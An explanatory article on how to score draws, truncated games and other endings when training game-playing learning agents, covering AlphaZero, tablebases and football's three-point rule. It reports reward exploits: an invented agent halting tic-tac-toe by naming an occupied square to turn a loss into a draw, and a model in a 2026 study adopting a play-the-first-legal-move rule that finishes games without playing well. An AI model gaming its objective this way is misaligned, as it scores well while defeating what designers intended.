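# Specifying a learning agent's objective when games can be drawn

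## Draws, rewards and learned agents

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The designer writes an objective, a rule that turns events into rewards, but does not show the agent which actions are correct. Agents trained this way now play backgammon, chess and Go better than the best human players.

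Board games suit the method because they end with a result. If a game can only be won or lost, the designer can simply score a win as 1 and a loss as 0. But many games can also be drawn, and a draw is the most common result among the strongest chess players. The designer then has to choose a number for a draw. That number affects which moves the agent learns to make, and a careless choice can leave the agent with no reason to defend itself.

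### One game of tic-tac-toe

Tic-tac-toe is small enough to show most of the vocabulary in a single game. Two players take turns marking squares on a three-by-three grid. The first player to get three marks in a line wins, and a full board without a line is a draw. Here the squares are numbered 1 to 9, row by row from the top left, and the agent plays X.

X opens in the corner, at 1. O takes the centre, 5. X takes the opposite corner, 9, and O takes 2, threatening to complete the middle column. Every move after that is a block: X at 8, O at 7, X at 3, O at 6, X at 4. Each block except the last also creates a new threat, so neither player gets a free move, and the board fills without a completed line.

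A complete game, from empty board to result, is an *episode*. The current position on the board is the *state*, and the agent's rule for choosing a square in each state is its *policy*. After each move the agent receives a *reward*. In the simplest set-up, every reward is 0 until the game is over, when the agent gets the number that the objective assigns to the *terminal outcome*, the result the episode ends with under its rules.

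The *return* is the sum of the rewards in one episode. Some designers discount it, multiplying a reward that arrives k steps later by γ^k, where γ is a number slightly below 1. Discounting also gives an agent in a lost position a reason to drag the game out, because with γ = 0.99, a loss worth −1 that is 100 steps away counts as only about −0.37. Without a discount, and with a reward only at the end, the return of a game of tic-tac-toe is the number assigned to its result.

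The agent has to choose its moves long before that number arrives, and for this it needs a *value function*: an estimate, for each state, of the return it can expect from there if it carries on with its present policy. One old and simple method keeps the estimates in a table. After a move from state s to state s′, the agent shifts its estimate for s a small fraction α of the way towards its estimate for s′:

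V(s) ← V(s) + α[V(s′) − V(s)]

Suppose the estimate for every unfinished position starts at 0.5, α is 0.1, and the game ends in a position worth 0. The estimate for the position just before the end drops from 0.5 to 0.45. Over many games, the changes spread back towards the opening. The agent usually picks the move that leads to the highest estimate, but occasionally tries another because it could otherwise miss better moves.

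The opponent can be a person, a fixed program or a copy of the agent. Playing against a copy is called *self-play*, and it is useful because the opponent improves as the agent does. In tic-tac-toe this leads to draws, because neither side can force a win when both play correctly. If X opens in a corner, for example, O must reply in the centre, since any other reply lets X force a win. Counting rotations and reflections of a board once, the game has 138 possible final boards. X has won on 91 of them, O has won on 44, and best play always ends on one of the three that are drawn.

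### When a draw is the best result available

A designer can reward only wins, giving the agent 1 for a win and 0 for a draw or a loss. This objective is sensible against a weak opponent, since the designer may only care how often the agent can exploit the opponent's mistakes. But a competent opponent can always prevent the agent from winning, and so can always hold its score to 0.

Wins-only scoring treats draws and losses alike, which is a more serious problem than the low scores. In the game above, X had to block at 8 to draw instead of lose. Both outcomes return 0, so the agent's estimates for blocking and not blocking converge to the same value, and training gives it no incentive to block.

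An agent rewarded only for wins learns to gamble if its opponent makes occasional mistakes. For example, a solid move might win 10% of the time and otherwise draw, while a risky one wins 15% of the time and otherwise loses. Wins-only scoring favors the risky move, 0.15 to 0.10. If a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the solid move is worth 0.10 and the risky one −0.70.

In self-play, if a draw is rewarded no more than a loss, a copy of the agent that is about to lose gains nothing by blocking, so both copies may stop learning to block. The share of games with a winner could then rise because the agents defend less well, and a designer who watches only the win count would probably mistake this for progress.

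Checkers, like tic-tac-toe, is a draw when neither side errs, even though it has roughly 5 × 10^20 possible positions. Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues (2007) proved this in *Checkers Is Solved*. They worked backwards from the end of the game, labelling all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces as a win, a loss or a draw. Then they searched forwards from the opening until the lines of play reached positions in that database. This produced an explicit strategy that gets at least a draw against any opponent, with either colour.

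Schaeffer and colleagues note that if one side makes a losing mistake, their stored proof may not show how to win, because the proof did not require that information. A policy that never loses can therefore still miss wins, so an agent meant to play well needs an objective that ranks a win above a draw as firmly as it ranks a draw above a loss.

Best play in chess is widely believed to lead to a draw, but no one has proved it. The best-known evidence from learned agents concerns AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by self-play, given only the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports a 100-game chess match, at one minute per move, between AlphaZero and Stockfish, then a world-champion chess program. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. An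 objective that counted only wins would give this result the same score as 28 wins and 72 losses.

*Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) describes a later experiment that compared chess with several variants that have altered rules. For each version, AlphaZero played 10,000 games against itself at one second per move and 1,000 at one minute per move. In the variant that lets players capture their own pieces, White's average score was 54.2% in the games at the end of training, 52.6% at one second and 50.8% at one minute, so the advantage of moving first shrank as play improved. An average close to 50% could also come from equal numbers of wins and losses, so these figures alone cannot establish a draw. The paper claims only that the starting positions might be drawn in theory.

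### Two senses of a legitimate draw

People call a draw legitimate in two senses, and a designer can achieve one without the other. In the first, the objective gives a draw its own value instead of counting it as a loss. In the second, the agent reached the draw by playing the game, not through a flaw in the program that runs or scores the game.

In an invented example, a designer scores tic-tac-toe at +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, but doesn't consider illegal moves. When a player names an occupied square, the program halts, finds no line of three on the board and records a draw. The agent is playing O. X holds squares 1, 3 and 7 and can complete a line at either 4 or 5, and the agent can block only one of them. If the agent has stumbled on the bug in earlier games, it names square 1 and gets 0 instead of −1.

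This objective gives a draw a reasonable value. The agent's behaviour is still an *exploit*, meaning that it scores well under the written objective but the designer would rank it lower after seeing how the agent got the score.

Suppose the designer reacts by scoring every draw as −1. The trick no longer helps O, which now gets −1 whatever it does. But the genuine draw from earlier, the nine-move game in which both sides found every block, also scores −1, so the agent again has no reason to block.

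It is better to fix the program than to change the value of a draw. For AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues set the probability of every illegal move to zero and rescaled the rest, so the agent could not choose an illegal move. This kind of repair works only when someone has thought of the flaw, and the draw value of 0 would not have revealed the bug to a designer who had missed it.

### AlphaZero's three numbers and what they leave open

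AlphaZero's scoring is the usual starting point for a game with draws. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, played only Go, treated every game as won or lost, and estimated the probability of winning. AlphaZero also plays chess and shogi, which can be drawn, so Silver and colleagues had it estimate the expected outcome instead, where the outcome z is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

A neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a single value v, its prediction of the game's result z. A search uses both to explore possible continuations, running 800 simulations for each move during training. The program plays both sides, choosing moves in proportion to how often the search visited them. After the game, the training step adjusts the network to bring its move probabilities closer to those visit proportions and to reduce the squared error (z − v)², which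 is the only place z enters the training. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in this way.

The average squared error is smallest when v equals the mean of z. With wins, draws and losses scored as 1, 0 and −1, that mean is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. If ten games from some position produce three wins, six draws and a loss, the right value is 0.2. If the six draws were losses instead, it would be −0.4. Wins-only scoring would give 0.3 in both cases, because it doesn't distinguish draws from losses.

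Many designers write the same scoring as 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. Adding one to AlphaZero's numbers and halving them gives these values. When every game ends with one such number, the change of scale does not change which policy is best.

The three numbers cover only games that end under the rules, but training also produces games that go on without ending. Silver and colleagues stopped chess and shogi games that passed a maximum length and recorded them as draws, so a 0 in their training data could mean either a draw under the rules or an unfinished game.

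They also do not determine what a draw is worth in a given situation. Since 0 lies halfway between −1 and +1, an agent trained on these numbers has no preference between a certain draw and an even chance of winning or losing. A player who needs to win the last round of a tournament would take the gamble, while one with Black against a stronger opponent would be glad of the draw. AlphaZero's record shows how much the colour of the pieces matters. In 1,200 games against Stockfish from twelve common openings, it won 40.3% and drew 58.8% with White, and won 8.0% and drew 88.8% with Black. On the +1, 0, −1 scale, it averaged about 0.40 a game as White and 0.05 as Black. A draw was therefore well below its usual result with White and very nearly equal to it with Black, but the objective scored both draws as 0.

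AlphaZero was rewarded only for the final result of each game, and a win in 30 moves counted the same as a win in 150. That was enough with millions of games to learn from. A designer with less computing power may want to reward progress during the game, and in chess the obvious measure of progress is *material*, the total conventional value of a player's pieces: 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. Chess programs usually count in *centipawns*, hundredths of a pawn, so a queen is worth 900.

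Programs also use centipawns for the output of an evaluation function, which *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) describes as a numeric score for how good a position is. When Stockfish played AlphaZero, its score combined material with other features, such as king safety and pawn structure. Stockfish resigned when its score stood at −900 for ten moves in a row, which is roughly like being a queen down. None of these values appears in the rules of chess. A player who is a queen ahead can still draw by stalemate, by carelessly leaving the opponent with no legal move while not in check.

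## Listing and scoring every way an episode can end

A game of chess can end in about a dozen ways, including stalemate, and the training program has to assign a result to each. A designer who codes checkmate as a win and every other ending as a draw has also scored resignations, time-outs and crashes as draws, probably without noticing. It helps to list all the endings before choosing a value for a draw.

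### The endings of chess

The Laws of Chess, published by the international chess federation (FIDE, 2023), set the result for most of the ways a game can end. Crashes and move limits are specific to computer play, and the designer has to decide what they count as.

| Ending | Result | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkmate | Win for the side giving mate | The position |
| Stalemate | Draw | The position |
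| Dead position (neither side can ever give mate) | Draw | The position |
| Repetition of a position | Draw on a claim at the third occurrence, automatic at the fifth | All earlier positions |
| No capture or pawn move | Draw on a claim after 50 moves by each side, automatic after 75 | A count of moves |
| Agreement | Draw | Both players, once each has moved |
| Resignation | Loss* | The player |
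| Time-out | Loss* | The clock |
| Second illegal move | Loss* | A count of illegal moves |
| Wrong starting position | None: the players start again | The arbiter |
| Crash | Designer's choice | The software |
| Move limit | Designer's choice | A count of moves |

*Draw if the opponent could not give mate by any series of legal moves.

The exception marked by the asterisk is easy to miss in code. If a player with a king and a rook runs out of time against a bare king, the game is a draw, because a bare king cannot give mate. A simulator that records every time-out as a loss scores that game wrongly. The exception for resignation is recent. According to FIDE's *new year new laws* (2022), a resignation used to give the opponent the win, and FIDE reworded the article for 2023 to deal with cases such as a player resigning against a bare king. Because the same event can have different results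 in two editions of the rules, the specification should name the edition it follows.

The program also has to test for checkmate before it applies the move limit, because a checkmate on the seventy-fifth move without a capture or pawn move still wins.

Some endings cannot occur because the agent has no action that produces them. AlphaZero's chess network chooses among 4,672 possible piece moves, so it cannot offer a draw and its self-play contains no draws by agreement. In matches, however, Silver and colleagues let AlphaZero resign at a win rate of 5%. When a game can end in a draw, such a threshold is safe only if it refers to the expected score. Otherwise, the agent could resign a position that it wins 3% of the time and draws the other 97%. In training games, a resignation is recorded as a loss because the agent expected to lose, so a mistaken estimate can produce data that seems to confirm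 it.

How to score a crash depends on what failed. If a training machine goes down, the designer can discard the game, because the crash is unrelated to how well the agent played. If the agent's own code hangs, the closest match is a loss, as when a player's clock runs out. Scoring this crash as a draw would reward a losing agent for crashing.

Under Japanese rules, a game of Go can end with "no result", which is distinct from a win, a draw or a loss. The players can agree to this ending when the same whole-board position keeps recurring and neither will deviate. In a tournament, they normally play another game. The natural value of "no result" is therefore the value of a new game, which is about ½ between equal players if a win is worth 1 and a loss 0.

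Deleting no-result games from the training data distorts the estimates by overrating whichever side is ahead. Suppose the agent wins 40% of games from some position, loses 20% and gets no result in 40%. If it wins half of the replays, the position is worth 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6. With the no-result games deleted, the agent appears to win 0.4/0.6 of the time, or about 67%. Many rule sets for computer Go avoid the problem by forbidding any move that recreates an earlier whole-board position.

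### What the agent has to see

Two chess positions can have the same arrangement of pieces but different values. Suppose White is a queen ahead and considering a move. White is winning if the resulting arrangement is new, but Black can claim a draw if it has already occurred twice with the same player to move. A network given only the arrangement of pieces gets the same input in both cases, so at best it can learn the average of the two results.

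Silver and colleagues therefore gave AlphaZero more than the current board. Its chess input includes the last eight positions and how often each has occurred, the number of moves without progress, the total number of moves played, and each side's remaining castling rights. The paper treats a third repetition, or fifty moves without progress, as an automatic draw, although in tournaments a player has to claim it. This simplification suits an agent that can only move pieces and so could not claim a draw.

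Designers who pass positions as text can lose part of this information. FEN, the usual one-line notation for a chess position, records the no-progress count and the move number but not the earlier positions. An agent that receives only a FEN string can tell when a fifty-move draw is near, but it has to keep its own record of the game to foresee a repetition.

In professional shogi, the fourth occurrence of a position normally means that the players start again, but if one of them has given check throughout the repetition, that player loses. Under a rule like this, the agent needs information about how the repetition came about as well as a repetition count.

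### Termination and truncation

Training programs also stop games for reasons unrelated to the rules. Two copies of an untrained agent can shuffle their pieces for hundreds of moves, and the designer would usually rather start a new game. Stopping an episode this way is called *truncation*, while an ending under the rules is called *termination*. The code resets the board in both cases, so it is easy to treat them alike. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes this as a common mistake and shows how to correct it.

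The correction concerns the target, the number towards which the agent shifts its estimate V(s) after a move from s to s′. If r is the reward for that move and γ the discount, the target y is:

y = r, if the rules ended the episode

y = r + γV(s′), otherwise, including at a truncation

As before, the agent moves V(s) a fraction α of the way to the target. *Bootstrapping* means using the agent's own estimate V(s′) in place of rewards it has not yet collected. After checkmate there are no further rewards, so the target is just r. A truncated game would have continued, so the target also includes V(s′) as an estimate of the remaining rewards.

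Suppose a win is worth +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, with no discount. White, a rook ahead in an endgame, reaches a position s′ from which it would win 92 games in 100, draw 6 and lose 2, so V(s′) is 0.9. The estimate for s, the position one move earlier, is also 0.9. The game reaches a 200-move training limit at s′, and the program stops it with a reward of 0. If the stop is treated as a truncation, the target for s is 0 + V(s′) = 0.9, and the estimate doesn't change. If it is treated as a termination, the target is 0. With α = 0.1, the estimate then falls to 0.81, and after twenty such games it is about 0.11, which rates being a rook ahead in this endgame as little better than a draw.

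A limit that stops fewer games causes a smaller error of the same kind. If it stops one in four of the games that pass through s, and the agent treats each stop as a termination, the estimated value of s settles around 0.675 instead of 0.9. The agent will then prefer a position worth 0.7 to s, and the error will spread back to the moves leading up to s.

The choice between scoring wins, draws and losses as +1, 0, −1 or as 1, ½, 0 matters when a program stops a game and gives a reward of 0, because that reward means a draw on the first scale and a loss on the second.

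AlphaZero labels every position in a game with the final result instead of bootstrapping its training targets, so when a chess game is scored as a draw for running too long, its opening and middlegame positions also get a 0. If White would win 60 games in 100 from some position, draw 30 and lose 10, the right value is 0.5, but if 15 of those wins run past the limit, the labels average 0.35. The network may learn to treat late positions differently because its input includes the total move count, but the count cannot help in the opening, when the game's length is still unknown. AlphaZero's results suggest that the cap did no serious harm. A designer with a tighter limit could instead label a truncated game with the network's estimate of its last position.

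Pardo and colleagues compared three ways of handling a time limit in a small grid with one goal worth 50 and another worth 20. Each move subtracted 1 from the reward, standing still subtracted nothing, and episodes stopped after three time steps. An agent that treated the limit as an ordinary ending and was not given the remaining time always headed for the nearer goal, even when it could not get there in time. An agent that was given the remaining time went for a goal only when it could reach it and otherwise stayed put. An agent that bootstrapped at the limit learned to head for the goal worth 50.

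The second agent's policy is right if the task itself lasts three steps, and the third agent's is right if the limit is only there for training. The first agent's policy is wrong in both cases.

The same difference appeared with a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. When it saw the time remaining, it learned to hurl itself forward just before the end, which gains distance but leaves it falling over. When trained with bootstrapping on episodes of a few hundred steps, it could hop for at least a million. Pardo and colleagues also noticed that on some tasks standard agents began well and then stalled, because they survived to the time limit more often as they improved. Agents learning board games could stall in the same way if better defence makes games longer.

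Bootstrapping, however, needs reliable estimates. An agent might wrongly value a blocked position at 0.9 and shuffle its pieces there until the game reaches the training limit. Without a discount, each target is another estimate of 0.9, so if every such game stops at the limit, nothing corrects the mistake. In chess, the rules on repetition and progress eventually force a result if the limit is long enough for them to apply. A long limit is therefore better than a short one, even when the code handles truncation correctly.

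### When the limit belongs to the task

A move limit can be treated as a rule of the game if it will still apply when people use the agent. For example, if a competition ends every game at move 150 and declares a result, reaching the limit is a termination with its own terminal outcome. The target there is r, as after checkmate, but the agent must be able to see how many moves remain.

Pardo and colleagues use a two-state task to show why an agent may need to observe the time. The agent starts in A, where it can wait for a reward of 0 or jump to B for a reward of 1. Once in B, it is trapped and receives a reward of -1 at every further step. The best policy is to wait in A and jump on the last step. An agent that cannot observe the time cannot identify that step, so the best it can do is never jump.

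The time left can also change how much risk is sensible. In another of their tasks, a driver behind a queue of cars has to reach an exit nine places ahead. Staying in line has a 50% chance of gaining a place. Overtaking has an 80% chance, but also a 10% chance of a crash that ends the episode. The agent whose input included the time left adjusted its overtaking to the time and distance remaining, while the agent without that input could only learn a fixed behaviour for each place in the queue. A chess player who needs a win before a move limit faces a similar choice.

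In a recent chess experiment, reaching a limit counted as a loss. Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Plasticity*, measured how efficiently language models with frozen weights improve at games through experience. Each game starts in a fresh context, and the model carries over only a library of Python tools, strategies and notes it has written. In each of the 20 rounds of the main chess condition, the model plays 16 training games against weakened versions of Stockfish, studies a stronger version's evaluation of its moves, and revises the library. Its progress is measured in further games that it never reviews.

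A win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. A game also scores 0 if it reaches 300 plies (a ply is one move by one side) or if the model fails to finish it, for example because it has used up its 64 model calls.

In a sixth-round game, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached the 300-ply limit and scored 0. It then rewrote the chess engine in its library. Engines normally value a draw at 0 centipawns, but the new version valued one at 60 in its own favour at ply 170, rising to 900 at ply 280. At that point, it would choose a draw over any advantage smaller than a queen.

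This change made sense given the scoring. Near the limit, a player who is ahead but has no quick mate is about to get 0, while a draw is worth half a point. If Singh and colleagues had scored over-long games as draws, as Silver and colleagues did, the change would not have raised the model's score.

The rule seems to have mattered in a later game, at round 18. The engine held on to a draw from ply 227 until Stockfish blundered at move 124, then gave mate on move 136 with 29 plies to spare. Singh and colleagues attribute the win to the blunder and credit the rule only with keeping the game going until then. This is one illustrated case, and it doesn't show what training by reward would have produced, because the model's weights were frozen and it instead edited a program after reading the record of a game.

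The chess prompt that Singh and colleagues print mentions the 64 calls but not the 300-ply limit, so the model apparently had to discover the limit from its results. Their Go prompt, by contrast, gives the cap of 75 actions and explains what happens when a game reaches it.

The penalty for unfinished games led GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, to adopt a poor rule for choosing moves. Its notes at round 20 included an instruction to play the first move in the list of legal moves, without comparing alternatives, to avoid running out of calls. In one game it followed this rule on every move, gave away a knight on move 3 and allowed mate on move 13. Some of its games ran out of calls anyway. Scoring an unfinished game as a loss gives the agent a reason to finish, but an agent that is losing most of its games can finish them without playing any better.

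Counting a game that reaches the limit as a loss causes another problem in self-play. Singh and colleagues could count it as a loss for the model because Stockfish was not learning from the result. With two copies of one agent, both would lose, and the game would no longer be zero-sum. AlphaZero uses a single value for both sides, treating a position worth 0.4 to one player as worth −0.4 to the other, which is correct only in a zero-sum game. A designer who wants to discourage long games this way would have to train with a separate value for each side.

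### Unfinished games decided on points

Some games settle an unfinished contest by counting points. In shogi, both kings can advance so far into the opposing camp that neither side has a realistic chance of mate. Under the professional rule, each player then scores 5 points for each rook or bishop and 1 for every other piece except the king. A player with fewer than 24 points loses, and if both have 24 or more, they play again. The pieces total 54 points, so a player with 31 or more wins.

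The rules of shogi use these points to decide the result of an impasse, unlike the similar material count in a chess program. An agent that gathers pieces to pass 24 is therefore playing for the terminal outcome itself. The designer still has to check that this ending is available to both sides. In their shogi matches, Silver and colleagues ran the opponent, Elmo, with its entering-king rule switched off, so Elmo could not claim a win this way.

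Tournaments for programs that play the strategy game StarCraft have similarly awarded timed-out games to the side with the higher in-game score. Here too, the score is part of the rules. The agent should see both the score and the time left, because with a minute to go it has to attack if it is behind but can wait if it is ahead.

A points rule must also define what counts in an unfinished position. In Go, AlphaZero's over-long games were scored by Tromp-Taylor rules, which count every stone on the board as alive, so a hopeless group that the opponent has not yet captured still scores for its owner. The scorer in Singh and colleagues' Go games removes dead stones before counting. The same final board can therefore have different winners under the two methods, and an agent trained under Tromp-Taylor scoring has to use moves to capture stones that a human opponent would concede.

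### Tablebases and wins that take too long

For chess positions with few pieces, the designer can look up the correct result in an *endgame tablebase*, a database built by working backwards from finished games. Schaeffer and colleagues used the same method for checkers. Chess tablebases cover positions with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. If a training game reaches its limit with seven pieces or fewer, the tablebase can supply the result instead of the agent's own estimate.

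The widely used Syzygy tablebases have five results: win, cursed win, draw, blessed loss and loss. Cursed wins and blessed losses come from the fifty-move rule. A *cursed win* is a position in which one side can force mate, but only by going more than fifty moves without a capture or pawn move, so the defender can claim a draw. A *blessed loss* is the same position from the defender's side.

Hashemi (2023) writes in *The Saving 75-move rule* that the fifty-move rule is meant to stop a player from going on indefinitely in a position that cannot be won. Tablebases show that it also stops players who could win, since some seven-piece wins take more than 500 moves.

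Programs often store the five results as 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. These numbers are only labels, and a designer who halves them and uses them as rewards makes a cursed win worth half as much as a win. If the task includes the fifty-move rule as an automatic draw, cursed wins and blessed losses should get the same value as draws. Without that rule, a cursed win should count as a win and a blessed loss as a loss.

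The stored result also assumes that the no-progress count is zero. Suppose a position is a tablebase win, but the next capture or pawn move is 30 moves away against the best defence. If the players have already made 25 moves without progress, the count will reach 50 before that capture or pawn move, so the position is a draw.

In tournament chess, a cursed win can still end in checkmate. Suppose the win needs 60 moves without a capture or pawn move. AlphaZero's version of chess ends the game as a draw after 50 such moves. Under FIDE's rules, the defender has to claim that draw, and if nobody does, the game continues and the mate on move 60 counts.

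## Choosing how much a draw is worth

After deciding which endings count as draws, the designer must choose how much a draw is worth. Half a win is the usual choice, but other values suit other aims, such as winning a tournament or qualifying for its next round.

### The indifference probability

Suppose the agent can have a certain draw or a gamble that wins with probability p and otherwise loses. The objective gives the three results the values u_win, u_draw and u_loss. An agent that maximises its expected return values the gamble at the average of its results, weighted by their probabilities:

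p × u_win + (1 − p) × u_loss

The agent prefers the gamble if this average is above u_draw. The gamble and the draw are worth the same when p equals

p* = (u_draw − u_loss) / (u_win − u_loss)

The *indifference probability*, p*, is the chance of winning at which the agent values a gamble between a win and a loss the same as a certain draw. With a p* of 0.4, the agent gives up a certain draw for any gamble that wins more than 40% of the time and otherwise loses.

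On a scale where a loss is 0 and a win is 1, the formula reduces to p* = u_draw. The *draw value*, the number a draw gets on that scale, therefore equals the indifference probability.

| Points for a win, draw and loss | p* | Gambles preferred to a certain draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1, ½, 0 | ½ | Those that win more often than they lose |
| 3, 1, 0 | ⅓ | Those that win more than one time in three |
| 1, 0, 0 (wins only) | 0 | All that have any chance of winning |
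| 1, 1, 0 (not losing only) | 1 | None |

AlphaZero's scoring of +1, 0, −1 also makes a draw worth ½ on a scale where a loss is 0 and a win is 1. The agent treats a draw the same as a loss if a draw is worth 0, and the same as a win if it is worth 1. In the second case, an agent that can checkmate next move has no reason to do so if it can also draw safely.

Sports leagues face the same choice when they set the points for results short of a win. *Tournament design*, a 2024 review of research on sports competitions, notes that making race wins relatively less valuable makes it more likely that the champion will have won no races. The 125cc champion in the 1999 Motorcycle Grand Prix, for example, had not won a race that season.

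A designer with no scoring rule to copy can find p* by considering gambles. Should the agent take a certain draw or a 50% chance of winning? If the draw is better, what about a 70% chance? The probability at which the answer changes is p*. Scoring a win as 1, a draw as p* and a loss as 0 then gives the agent the designer's preferences. Most people will find these questions easier than deciding how many points a draw deserves.

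### A safe line and a sharp line

Few positions offer a certain draw. More often the agent chooses between lines of play that can each end in any of the three results. Suppose a safe line wins 10% of games, draws 85% and loses 5%, while a sharp line wins 45%, draws 10% and loses 45%. With a draw value of d, they are worth:

safe: 0.10 + 0.85d

sharp: 0.45 + 0.10d

The two lines are worth the same when 0.75d = 0.35, so the agent's preference switches at a draw value of about 0.47. With d = ½, the safe line is worth 0.525 and the sharp line 0.50, so the agent plays the safe line. With d = ⅓, the safe line is worth 0.38 and the sharp line 0.48, so it plays the sharp line.

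In 100 games, changing from the safe line to the sharp one replaces 75 draws with 35 wins and 40 losses. In effect, the agent trades each of those draws for a 35/75 chance of a win, or about 47%, and otherwise a loss. This chance is the switching point, and the agent should choose the sharp line if its indifference probability is lower.

At a draw value of ½, the safe line is ahead by only 0.025, and an agent's estimates can easily be wrong by more. If the sharp line really won 48% and lost 42%, it would be worth 0.53 and would be the better choice. Lowering the draw value from 0.50 to 0.45 also reverses the preference, but lowering it further to 0.40 has no additional effect here. A change in the draw value affects only the decisions whose switching points it crosses, so the designer can't tell from its size alone how much behaviour will change.

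### When changing the scale changes the policy

Multiplying all three values by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, leaves p* unchanged. *LLM-Gomoku* (Wang, 2025) describes AlphaZero-style training as giving 10 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. The best policy is the same as with +1, 0 and −1.

The size of the rewards can still affect how well training works. If Silver and colleagues had made AlphaZero's rewards ten times as large, the squared error in its result predictions would have been a hundred times as large, and training would have done little to improve its move predictions unless the researchers rebalanced the two losses.

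Discounting causes a more serious problem because it can change the best policy. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent can either take a draw at once or play on for a certain win 100 moves away. The win is worth about 0.37 on both usual scales. An agent scored 1, ½, 0 takes the draw, which is worth 0.5, but an agent scored +1, 0, −1 plays on because the draw is worth 0. On the 1, ½, 0 scale, the agent prefers an immediate draw to any win 69 or more moves away.

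Discounting shrinks distant rewards towards 0, so a game that never ends returns 0. On the 1, ½, 0 scale, this is as bad as a loss, so the agent has an incentive to finish drawn games quickly but no reason to prolong lost ones. If the scale is +1, 0, −1, endless play is worth the same as a draw. The agent then has an incentive to prolong lost games, and it makes no difference when a drawn game ends.

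Centring the scale on the draw doesn't remove every distortion caused by discounting. If a gamble leads to either a win after 100 moves or a loss after 20, the discounted win is worth 0.37 and the discounted loss −0.82. The agent then needs a 69% chance of winning before it prefers the gamble to an immediate draw, although p* is ½ without discounting.

A penalty for each move can have the same effect as discounting. Suppose there is no discount, but the agent loses 0.006 points per move. The win 100 moves away is then worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 on either scale, so the agent scored 1, ½, 0 again takes the draw and the agent scored +1, 0, −1 again plays on. A win is worth half a point more than a draw on the first scale and a full point more on the second, so the agent will play up to 83 moves for a win on the first and up to 166 on the second.

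With discounting, the designer can multiply every reward by the same positive number but shouldn't add a constant to the rewards for a win, draw or loss. With a penalty for each move, the designer can add a constant to those rewards if every game receives exactly one of them, but has to multiply the penalty by the same number as the rewards.

### Why three points for a win breaks the constant sum

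Football leagues used to give two points for a win and one for a draw. English football began giving three points for a win in 1981, and FIFA, football's world governing body, adopted the change in 1995. As *Why winning a soccer game is worth 5 points* (2023) points out, the change cut the value of a draw from ½ to ⅓ of a win.

The change also made the total number of points awarded in a match depend on the result. The total is always two under 2-1-0 scoring, but under 3-1-0 scoring it is three if one team wins and two if they draw. *Changing rewards in contests* (Guedes and Machado, 2002) describes this as a move from a zero-sum reward to a non-zero-sum one.

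Under 3-1-0 scoring, two teams that meet twice in a season each average 1.5 points per match if they trade wins, but only 1 if they draw both matches. Two evenly matched teams can therefore gain by agreeing to win one match each, which would gain them nothing under 2-1-0 scoring. The working paper *Three-Point-For-Win in Soccer* argues that the 3-1-0 rule encourages such trading, especially in long tournaments.

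If a win is worth 3 points, a draw 1 and a loss 0, the losing copy in a single game of self-play has no reason to throw the game, because it still scores more by drawing. But the average self-play score becomes misleading. A policy under which White always wins averages 1.5 points per player, while one that always defends well enough to draw averages 1. A designer who compares training runs by this average could choose the policy with the weaker defence.

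The scoring also does not fit AlphaZero's single value for both sides, in which one player's value is the negative of the other's. If a win is +1 and a loss −1, a draw with p* = ⅓ is worth −⅓ to both players. The designer can train a separate value for each side. Alternatively, with a win worth 1 and a loss 0, the designer can keep the sum constant by making a draw worth ⅓ to one player and ⅔ to the other, much as chess engines do with a setting called contempt.

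### What three points did to football

The football reform is useful evidence because it changed the value of a draw relative to a win without changing how the game is played. When the score is level, a team used to gain one point by scoring and lose one by conceding. It now gains two by scoring and still loses one by conceding, so it has more reason to attack. But a team that is one goal ahead now loses two points instead of one if it concedes, so it has more reason to defend.

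Moschini (2010), in *Incentives and Outcomes in a Strategic Setting*, built a game-theoretic model of these incentives and tested it on 30 years of data from 35 countries. The three-point rule led to a statistically significant increase in expected goals and a decrease in the share of draws.

Football changed in other ways over that period, so it helps to have matches that the rule did not affect. *Are Three Points for a Win Really Better Than Two?* (Dilger and Geyer, 2009) uses German cup matches, since a knockout competition awards no league points. Compared with the cup, the German league had fewer draws and more narrow wins after the change, and leading teams played more defensively.

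In *Does the Three-Point Rule Make Soccer More Exciting?*, Lee and Parinduri (2016) looked for a sudden change in the same league when the three-point rule came in. They found no evidence of more decisive matches, more goals or smaller winning margins, but some evidence that teams losing at half-time scored more in the second half.

The disagreement is hard to resolve. Csató and Winkelmann (2025), in *Encouraging offensive play*, review these and other studies. One argues that the share of draws in the German league fluctuates too much to isolate the rule's effect. They also report evidence from Portugal that a larger reward for winning makes the weaker team more defensive when the teams are badly matched.

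These results are a poor guide to how strongly a trained agent would react. Research in the same review suggests that footballers weigh losses more heavily than gains, so they may keep playing for a draw even after its value in points has fallen. An agent trained only on the result has no such aversion unless it is built into the objective. The agent's response should still depend on the score, as it does for footballers. Lowering the draw value makes attacking more attractive when the game is level and protecting a lead more important when the agent is ahead, so anyone measuring only the draw rate could miss two opposite changes in behaviour.

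The draw rate is an unreliable basis for choosing the draw value, because it depends on the draw value already in use. *Why winning a soccer game is worth 5 points* infers scoring rules from match results in roughly this way. Matches played under 2-1-0 suggested 1-0-0, a draw value of 0, while matches played under 3-1-0 suggested 5-1-0, a draw value of ⅕. The paper concludes that observing games under one scoring rule can't settle the right rule, and it recommends making small adjustments and checking after each one. The same problem arises in self-play, where a new draw value changes the policy and therefore the draw rate.

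### When a draw is enough

Points are often only a means to something else, such as a title or a place in the next round. If Q_win, Q_draw and Q_loss are the team's chances of qualifying after each result, then the draw value for that match is

p* = (Q_draw − Q_loss) / (Q_win − Q_loss)

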